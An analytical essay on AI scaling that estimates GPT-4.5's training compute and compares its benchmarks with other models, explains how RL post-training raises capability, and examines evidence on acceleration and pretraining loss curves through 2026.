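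OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, the middle of both ranges gives about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times the estimate for GPT-4. The low ends of the ranges give 5 times the GPT-4 estimate, and the high ends give 24 times. At the usual price of about $2 per chip-hour, the middle estimate would cost $370 million.

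The table gives OpenAI's scores, in percent, for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
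| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4o is a better baseline here than the original GPT-4 because its post-training was similar to GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o too. GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, 18 higher on GPQA and 27 higher on AIME, but only 7 higher on SWE-bench. Even that 7-point gain is uncertain, because SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI reported a score of 61.0% for o3-mini in February and 49.3% in April.

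GPT-4.5 also outperformed the reasoning models on factual knowledge. It scored 78% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, against 55% for OpenAI's larger reasoning model o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. That fits Li's finding that recall of facts depends mostly on a model's total size.

Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* infers that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large as GPT-4o, since large models cost disproportionately more to serve and OpenAI may have added a markup to discourage use. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated, GPT-4.5 would have 1 trillion. That seems too low, because OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model and GPT-4 probably had 1.8 trillion parameters. Scaling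 GPT-4's size by the square root of the tenfold increase in compute gives about 6 trillion.

### Checking GPT-4.5 against Llama 3

Scaling laws predict only a small drop in total loss from ten times the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.18, so a compute-optimal run with ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Starting from GPT-4's compute, the total loss would fall from about 1.90 to 1.87. Outsiders couldn't measure GPT-4.5's loss, so they relied on benchmark scores.

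Chow and Gross-Whitaker (2025), in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, wanted models that differed in pretraining compute and little else, so they chose the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and which Meta released over eight months of 2024. They fitted a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and compared the prediction with GPT-4.5's results. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), which summarizes an interview with Gross-Whitaker, gives a slightly less favourable account, in which GPT-4.5 did a little better than predicted in some areas and a little worse in others.

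The method assumes that Meta got about the same capability from each unit of compute in all eight models. Chow and Gross-Whitaker justify this by the short time between the releases, but the models differed in more than compute. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter one and training them on the outputs of larger models, so they benefited from compute that isn't counted in their own training runs. This probably raises the low end of the trend and makes it too flat, which makes GPT-4.5 more likely to land above it. Llama 3.3 70B is also a problem for the assumption, because Meta advertised it as performing about as well as the 405B model, which had nearly six times as many parameters, and credited better post-training.

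A trend line through Meta's models reflects Meta's data and training methods as well as its compute. If OpenAI had better data or better post-training, GPT-4.5 would land above the line even if the extra compute had done less than expected. Chow and Gross-Whitaker partly addressed this by starting from GPT-4's scores and adding the gain that the trend predicts for GPT-4.5's additional compute, and they got very similar results. But they also assumed that training had become four times as efficient each year, or 16 times over two years, which turns a tenfold increase in compute into a 160-fold increase in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the predicted gain then comes from better methods rather than from more compute.

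The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute also matters, because if scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a 24-fold increase should raise them roughly twice as much as a 5-fold one. A reader commenting on the essay adds that post-training has become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so generations are very hard to compare without access to the base models.

The Llama check is decent evidence that pretraining didn't suddenly stop working at GPT-4.5's scale, but much weaker evidence that the extra compute delivered its full predicted gain. By 2025, matching a trend drawn through 2024 models wasn't difficult, since much cheaper models could do it too.

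### Price and timing, or too small a gain

Supporters of scaling think GPT-4.5 worked and the product failed for other reasons. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the model "really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". But users compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models rather than the two-year-old GPT-4. Chow and Gross-Whitaker think this was the main reason it disappointed, since the models released in between had already delivered much of the improvement.

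GPT-4.5 was poorly timed. Epoch AI thinks its training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI's first reasoning model was out months before GPT-4.5 reached customers. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions speculation that OpenAI had decided the model wasn't worth serving, then released it because the company had more chips and faced pressure from DeepSeek. When it came out, Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and said OpenAI had run out of GPUs and couldn't offer it to all subscribers at once.

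Some of GPT-4.5's strengths may also be hard to measure. Altman said it was the first model that people had emailed OpenAI about so passionately, asking the company never to stop offering it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, at first thought GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5, with everything about 20% better. He then posted both models' answers to five prompts and asked people which they preferred. Most people chose GPT-4's answer on four of the five. Five prompts is a very small sample, but the result doesn't support the idea that GPT-4.5 brought a large improvement that benchmarks missed.

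Even if GPT-4.5 was on trend, sceptics can argue that the gain was too small to matter because companies were getting better results from smaller models. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the cheaper model scored higher than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified (54.6% to 38.0%) and AIME (48.1% to 36.7%). GPT-4.5 had smaller leads on GPQA (69.5% to 66.3%) and a hard instruction-following test (54.0% to 49.1%).

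In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025 because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities and much cheaper and faster. ChatGPT subscribers kept access until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 may understate the value of GPT-4.5's large pretraining run. The AI Futures Project guesses that OpenAI generally uses its smartest models to produce training data for newer ones. If GPT-4.1 learned from GPT-4.5's outputs, some of its quality came from that run. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained GPT-4.1 this way.

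Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". The Decoder reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as significantly smaller, outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas, and suggested that advances in synthetic data since 2023 were one reason. But Scott Wu of the coding company Cognition found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same overall on its internal benchmark. GPT-4.5 did better on tasks involving software architecture, and Claude did better at writing and editing code.

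Epoch AI roughly estimates that post-training for reasoning could match the performance of a model with ten times the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training do as well as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. That saving is as large as the increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI warns that the estimate rests on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, for example, o3-mini was far behind even GPT-4o.

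Customers of reasoning models also pay for the reasoning, so an answer can cost more than the price per token suggests. A 500-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents. If o1 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length, it cost 33 cents, even at o1's lower price of $60 per million output tokens. Chow and Gross-Whitaker expect companies to return to pretraining partly for this reason, since a smarter base model needs fewer reasoning tokens. In 2025, however, o3-mini's low price weakened their argument. They put it at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's, so the same 5,500 tokens would have cost less than 2 cents.

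Even if scaling worked as predicted, the extra pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 seems not to have been worth the money for mathematics and coding in early 2025. No other model on the market matched it on factual knowledge, however. Comparing GPT-4.5 with a smaller model after giving both the same reasoning training would be more informative, but OpenAI has never published such a comparison.

### The difficulty of the run and the cost of the next one

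Members of the GPT-4.5 team described the work in a 2025 video, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes. The team started about two years before the release and spent a year on planning and trial runs before training began. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

OpenAI wanted another tenfold jump in compute over GPT-4, and no single cluster had enough chips for it. So it spread the run over several clusters, which the software used for GPT-4 could not have handled. In ordinary large-scale training, each chip processes part of the same batch of text, and the chips must combine their results before any can start the next step. A slow connection between clusters or one broken chip can therefore hold up every chip.

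Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes, and a run on a million chips every 2.6 minutes. In the GPT-4.5 run, failure rates were highest at the beginning, because the hardware was new and the team had not yet learned how it failed. At one point the team's status tracker projected that the run would take two years.

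One bug caused crashes once every hundred or thousand steps. It was in a summation function in the open-source library PyTorch, on a code path that few other users reached. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, this one got the fewest votes. Fixing it removed several faults that had looked unrelated. In a smaller run, the team could have tolerated such a rare error or might never have noticed it.

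Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what the old system could keep running. For the next tenfold step, he wanted training software that could keep running through hardware failures without constant attention. That step therefore takes years of engineering as well as ten times as many chip-hours. A company that spends those years on one pretraining run has fewer people and chips for post-training, where experiments are smaller and results come sooner.

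Compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but the team said that some kinds of data were a tighter limit than compute for GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the team's estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently from data than humans do. The researchers expected to close some of the gap with many small improvements, "10% here, 20% there". Under Chinchilla's rule, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. With a fixed supply of text, the team would need about twelve 10% improvements in data efficiency, or six or seven 20% ones, to make up the difference.

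Some of these costs fall mainly on the first run at a given scale. After building the new system, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people, and a second GPT-4.5 would presumably have been easier too. The cost of chips doesn't fall in the same way. At 2024 prices, a run ten times larger than GPT-4.5 would have cost about $3.7 billion, roughly three quarters of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all research and training compute that year. Even GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is only about four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and some of that compute probably went into RL.

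## GPT-5 and the gains made after pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both gains were 12 points, but the second took five months instead of two years. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so a larger pretraining run can't explain the improvement. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

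### How post-training raises capability

Fine-tuning works like pretraining on a small scale, but uses examples such as worked solutions to maths problems instead of general text. A base model trained on many exam papers might continue a question with another question, but after fine-tuning it is much more likely to continue with a solution. The supply of examples limits this method, because a person or another model has to write them.

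RL needs only problems and a way to check the answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up for mathematics. In each round, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program then scores the final answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

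The program cannot identify which step made a solution succeed, so it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. But habits such as checking a result or starting again after a dead end appear more often in successful attempts, so they become more common over thousands of rounds. In the example, the model could already solve the problem one time in four. If training raises that to nine times in ten, the model has become more capable without learning any new mathematics.

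This also explains why RL depends on the base model. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each one scores the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt gets at least one right answer on 81% of such problems, compared with 15% at a 1% chance and under 2% at a 0.1% chance. A better base model can therefore learn from more problems. Problems can also become too easy, so Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it in 90% of its attempts.

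DeepSeek's models show how much post-training can add to a fixed base. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, a month later. By Epoch AI's estimate, the additional training raised total compute by about 18%. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, 6.6 points more than V3's 133.1, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. GPT-4.5 scored 8.6 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with roughly six times the compute, if GPT-4o took the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI infers from its benchmark scores. DeepSeek also released an updated V3 in March 2025, which Epoch AI assumes came from the same pretraining run. The update was not a reasoning model, but it scored 137.1, within a point of GPT-4.5, which probably used some 65 times as much compute. The scores are uncertain by a few points either way, which is small next to the difference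 in compute.

### GPT-5's training compute

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a wide range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The central estimate is about three times GPT-4's compute and under a third of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's notes on xAI's Grok 4 show how it makes such estimates. It assumed that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, and that RL added 10% to this in the low case and 100% in the high case. It then took the geometric mean of the two totals. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the assumptions about the base model and the amount of RL. The top of GPT-5's range also overlaps the bottom of GPT-4.5's, so it isn't possible to tell from the estimates alone which run was larger.

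Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. If a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining. If OpenAI had limited chips, it therefore had a strong reason to spend more on post-training first.

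OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the training tasks to do so. RL experiments are slower and more expensive with a large model, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company. Lower serving costs may also have favored a smaller model, although OpenAI could have reduced those by distilling a larger one.

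Less compute for the final run doesn't mean that GPT-5 was cheaper to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on financial projections reported by The Information. A run of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $110 million at the price per operation that puts GPT-4.5 at $370 million. That is little more than 1% of the 2025 total. Much of the rest went on experiments, including those used to work out how to do the post-training.

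A compute multiplier calculated from final runs leaves out these experiments, so it understates how much compute post-training used. It also leaves out the pretraining of any larger model that generated training data for GPT-5, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how to count that.

### Scaling curves for RL

Khatri and colleagues wanted to do for RL what the scaling laws had done for pretraining: predict the result of a long run from the beginning of it. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted the formula

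R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, roughly the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 20% of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

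The researchers tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's results closely followed the prediction. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this tested predictability more than general ability. Scores also rose steadily on AIME, which was outside the training set.

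The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger change than the difference of about 0.02 between three repeats of one recipe. The same fix made little difference once the other improvements were in place, so these gains don't simply add up. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens slowed early training but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, so relying on small RL experiments is risky unless researchers fit the whole curve.

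The ceiling also depends on the base model. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute. The two models differed in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of extra pretraining. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) supports the general point, finding that the best model size for RL grows as a power of the training compute. A lab that keeps raising its RL budget will therefore eventually want a larger model.

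Another 2026 paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the measured range very well, because most runs stop long before scores approach the ceiling. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were worse for coding and planning, where training is noisier. Companies have been increasing compute tenfold at a time, well beyond that range, so neither formula is much help in predicting when more RL will stop improving a model.

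### Ord's million-fold estimate

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL scales very badly. He used two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. One shows the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% as the model uses 100 times more compute to answer. The other shows the score rising from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could still count the factors of ten.

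A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added half as many points as the same increase in compute for longer thinking. Going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, the score rose at a similar rate, from 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, six instead of three, so matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute.

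The 10,000-fold figure comes fairly directly from the charts. The million-fold figure is much less well supported, because Ord got it by multiplying exponents from different models, tasks and methods, and small errors in an exponent become large errors in the result. A reader commenting on *How well does RL scale*, a copy of the essay, guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, rather than Ord's three times as many. By that guess, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would correspond to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

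The same reader objected to Ord's explanation, which was that RL extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, since a long attempt may end in a single right-or-wrong signal. The reader argued that a constant inefficiency would shift the whole curve to the right without flattening it. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

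Longer attempts can reduce the gains from additional training compute. According to Ord, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during R1's training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds. This alone would halve the slope of performance plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Developers could avoid some of this loss by controlling the length of attempts.

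A shortage of problems may explain more of the gentle slope in OpenAI's charts. Khatri and colleagues' curves are much steeper than Ord's. With B = 2, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with only four times the compute. For the same gain to take 10,000 times the compute, B would have to be 0.3. But Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on one set of problems, while OpenAI's charts span successive models. Perhaps OpenAI climbed several steep curves in turn, each with new problems or a better recipe, and together they look like one gentle slope. In that case, the supply of good problems limits RL as much as compute does. The reader similarly argued that RL compute was so cheap at first that labs increased it faster than their data, and that the slope should improve when they increase both.

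Ord argues that RL helps mainly by letting a model use longer chains of thought. In the example he studied, the reasoning model could use about 30 times as many tokens as its base model, and those extra tokens produced most of the gain. Customers pay for the extra tokens with every answer. Ord doubts that ordinary subscribers, who pay around a dollar a day, would ever pay more than about ten dollars a day.

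Another commenter thought this understated the contribution of RL. If an old model can't solve a problem however long it thinks, RL that lets a new one solve it has raised the limit of what models can do. A model that finishes longer and more valuable jobs can also be sold for more. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking possible, so they disagreed mostly about what to call the resulting gain. The label matters little to a developer, because a base model without RL couldn't make good use of 30 times as many tokens.

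### The change of pace in 2024

If post-training produced large gains for little compute, progress should have sped up when companies discovered it. Epoch AI looked for a change by fitting two joined straight lines to the 17 record ECI scores set between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold with 90% confidence, and the bend could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

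OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after the best date and slightly outside that interval. A later analysis by Epoch AI treats reasoning and other models separately. The reasoning record rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 6-point average combines a slow period and a fast one. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the non-reasoning record rose only from 126.2 to 127.6. It then rose by 10 points in under eleven months, or about 11 a year, to GPT-4.5. Progress in models without reasoning training had also sped up, so better data, ordinary post-training or more compute must have contributed to the acceleration.

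Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, a combined mathematics index, and the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved on these three measures two to three times as fast as other models.

WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no sign of a speed-up. This may be because companies hadn't trained models for such conditions, though WeirdML has only about a year of earlier results to compare with. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL works best. Epoch AI also points out that RL, reasoning tokens and compute per answer all increased within a few months of each other,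 so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the speed-up.

The industry record can also hide what happened inside each company. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. Epoch AI's scores up to that summer give this picture:

| Company | Period | Best ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
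| OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 to September 2025 | 130.0 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

OpenAI gained almost 14 points in four months with o1, between its two periods. Anthropic's change came about a year later and is less certain, because it depends on Claude Fable 5. If the last period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the pace is only 16 points a year.

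The arrival of reasoning models could explain OpenAI's jump but not Anthropic's, since Anthropic had already released one by February 2025. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have caught up after lagging on the ECI, or that it increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Claude Mythos, the model class that includes Fable 5. The second explanation would make Anthropic's jump partly a return to pretraining. Separate jumps by two companies can produce a straight line of record scores, even if neither company progresses steadily.

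### Whether the speed-up was a one-off

Several people had expected the fast pace to end soon. Their argument starts from how little RL compute companies used at first. The table shows the cost of repeatedly increasing RL compute tenfold while pretraining stays fixed.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
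| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The early increases in RL compute cost almost nothing. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL had already used as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would end cheap RL scaling.

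Once RL accounts for half of a training run's compute, RL compute can't grow much faster than the whole run. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. At that rate, RL compute would grow by about 0.6 factors of ten a year, instead of the 3 it gains by growing tenfold every four months. If each factor of ten adds the same number of points, the annual gain from more RL would fall by about four fifths.

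According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain their rate of RL scaling for more than one or two years. Progress should therefore slow by early 2027 at the latest, unless another source of gains replaces RL scaling.

The ECI shows no slowdown so far. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record score rose by 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 14.9 points a year. OpenAI's standard models did not slow either, gaining 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12.2 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. No model beat Fable 5 during the rest of that summer, but the pause was short.

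Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models up to June, projected a record score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The comparison is slightly rough because the index's statistical method changed a week earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Still, the score is at the top of the range, and a slowdown would have put it near the bottom.

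These results count against the prediction that overall progress would slow, but they don't show that RL still gives the same returns. Companies also increased pretraining in 2026, as Epoch AI had expected for GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 47 times GPT-4's. The additional pretraining may have made up for some of the gains that RL no longer provided, or given RL a better base to work on. No leading company has published how it divided its 2026 compute between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

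DeepSeek's results are a hint that post-training could still produce gains. V4 Pro scored 149.2 at its release in April 2026, and the 13 August version scored 155.2. If the two share a base model, as the unchanged name suggests, post-training added 6 points in less than four months. However, DeepSeek may have been further from the limit of what post-training can add than the richer American companies were.

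A commenter on Ord's essay argued that labs might keep devoting a large share of compute to RL despite poor returns, because some skills, such as operating a particular kind of software, hardly appear in ordinary text and models can learn them only by practising. If those skills are valuable enough, a lab could sensibly devote 70% of its compute to RL, even if 5% would be ideal for the abilities that pretraining also teaches.

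### Gains at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) measured more directly how much models improve without a better base model. OpenAI had proposed limiting the pace of AI by capping pretraining loss, and critics replied that models with the same loss would keep improving through post-training. Ivanov tested the critics' claim on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

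The sample contains 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov ran their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all published after the models' training data ended. Ivanov also corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers. The regression then predicts a finished model's ECI from two things:

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

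The coefficient c is the gain per year between models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so a model from July 2026 would score about 10 points higher than one from January 2025 with the same loss. The two inputs together account for 90% of the variation in scores.

Over the same period, the record among open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the result held everywhere, a cap on pretraining loss would at best halve the speed of progress. The choice of text made little difference. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's own loss figures used code, which newer models would do better on anyway because they train on more of it.

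The 52% covers everything that raises the ECI without lowering the loss on Ivanov's texts. RL is probably a large part of it, and so are better fine-tuning examples, answers copied from stronger models, longer chains of thought and practice on problems like those in the benchmarks. Some of it may come from pretraining, because a lab that adds worked mathematics to its training text could improve its benchmark scores while barely changing how well the model predicts a news article.

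The other 48% can't be attributed to pretraining compute alone, because better text or a better design can also lower a base model's loss, and the regression doesn't separate the three. The two rates also come from different groups, since 6.9 describes all 19 models and 13.3 describes only the record holders. If small models improved faster than large ones at a given loss, the ratio would overstate what post-training did for the best models.

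The formula also assumes that a year of better post-training adds the same number of points to every base model. Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, since the larger model had a higher ceiling and needed less RL to beat the smaller one. If a good base makes post-training more effective, part of the gain comes from the combination and can't be credited to either one alone. Nineteen models, some of them successive releases from the same lab, are too few to estimate this effect well. Ivanov found that using only one lab's models could shift the result considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Because the formula fits one constant rate to 18 months, it also can't show whether the gains were already slowing.

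Ivanov is unsure that the share applies to closed models. Open developers can train on the answers of stronger closed models, which raises their scores without a better base model and without having to discover the methods themselves. The leading companies have no stronger outside model to learn from, so their share could be lower. But they can also afford much more RL and more specialised tasks, which would make it higher. Under a cap, they would move people and chips from pretraining to post-training, and no model in Ivanov's sample comes from a lab that had to do this.

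## The pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's pretraining from its finished products, whose abilities also depend on post-training. On 22 November Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan replied with a curve for Anthropic. They were discussing whether companies could use loss to set shared limits on the pace of AI. The curves also give the most direct view so far of how much leading companies' base models have improved.

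### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested 13 base models on the same sample of held-out code from its own codebase. The main figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Loss | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
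|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | further "transformative capabilities", which he expects |

The rise from 40% to 47% compounds with each token, so a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct 100-token continuation about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

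Pachocki matched the capabilities to the losses after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The mathematics probably also depended on RL and long reasoning. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so the chart leaves out whatever that reasoning contributed.

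### A sevenfold change in slope

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two joined straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model.

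The two lines are fitted to only 13 models, so a few points have a large effect on each slope. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

A straight line also describes the years before 2026 poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it had already fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Loss therefore showed almost no lasting decline for nearly three years after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 is the exception, scoring about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The steeper line falls by about 0.12 from February to mid-November 2026, more than the earlier line does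 in three years.

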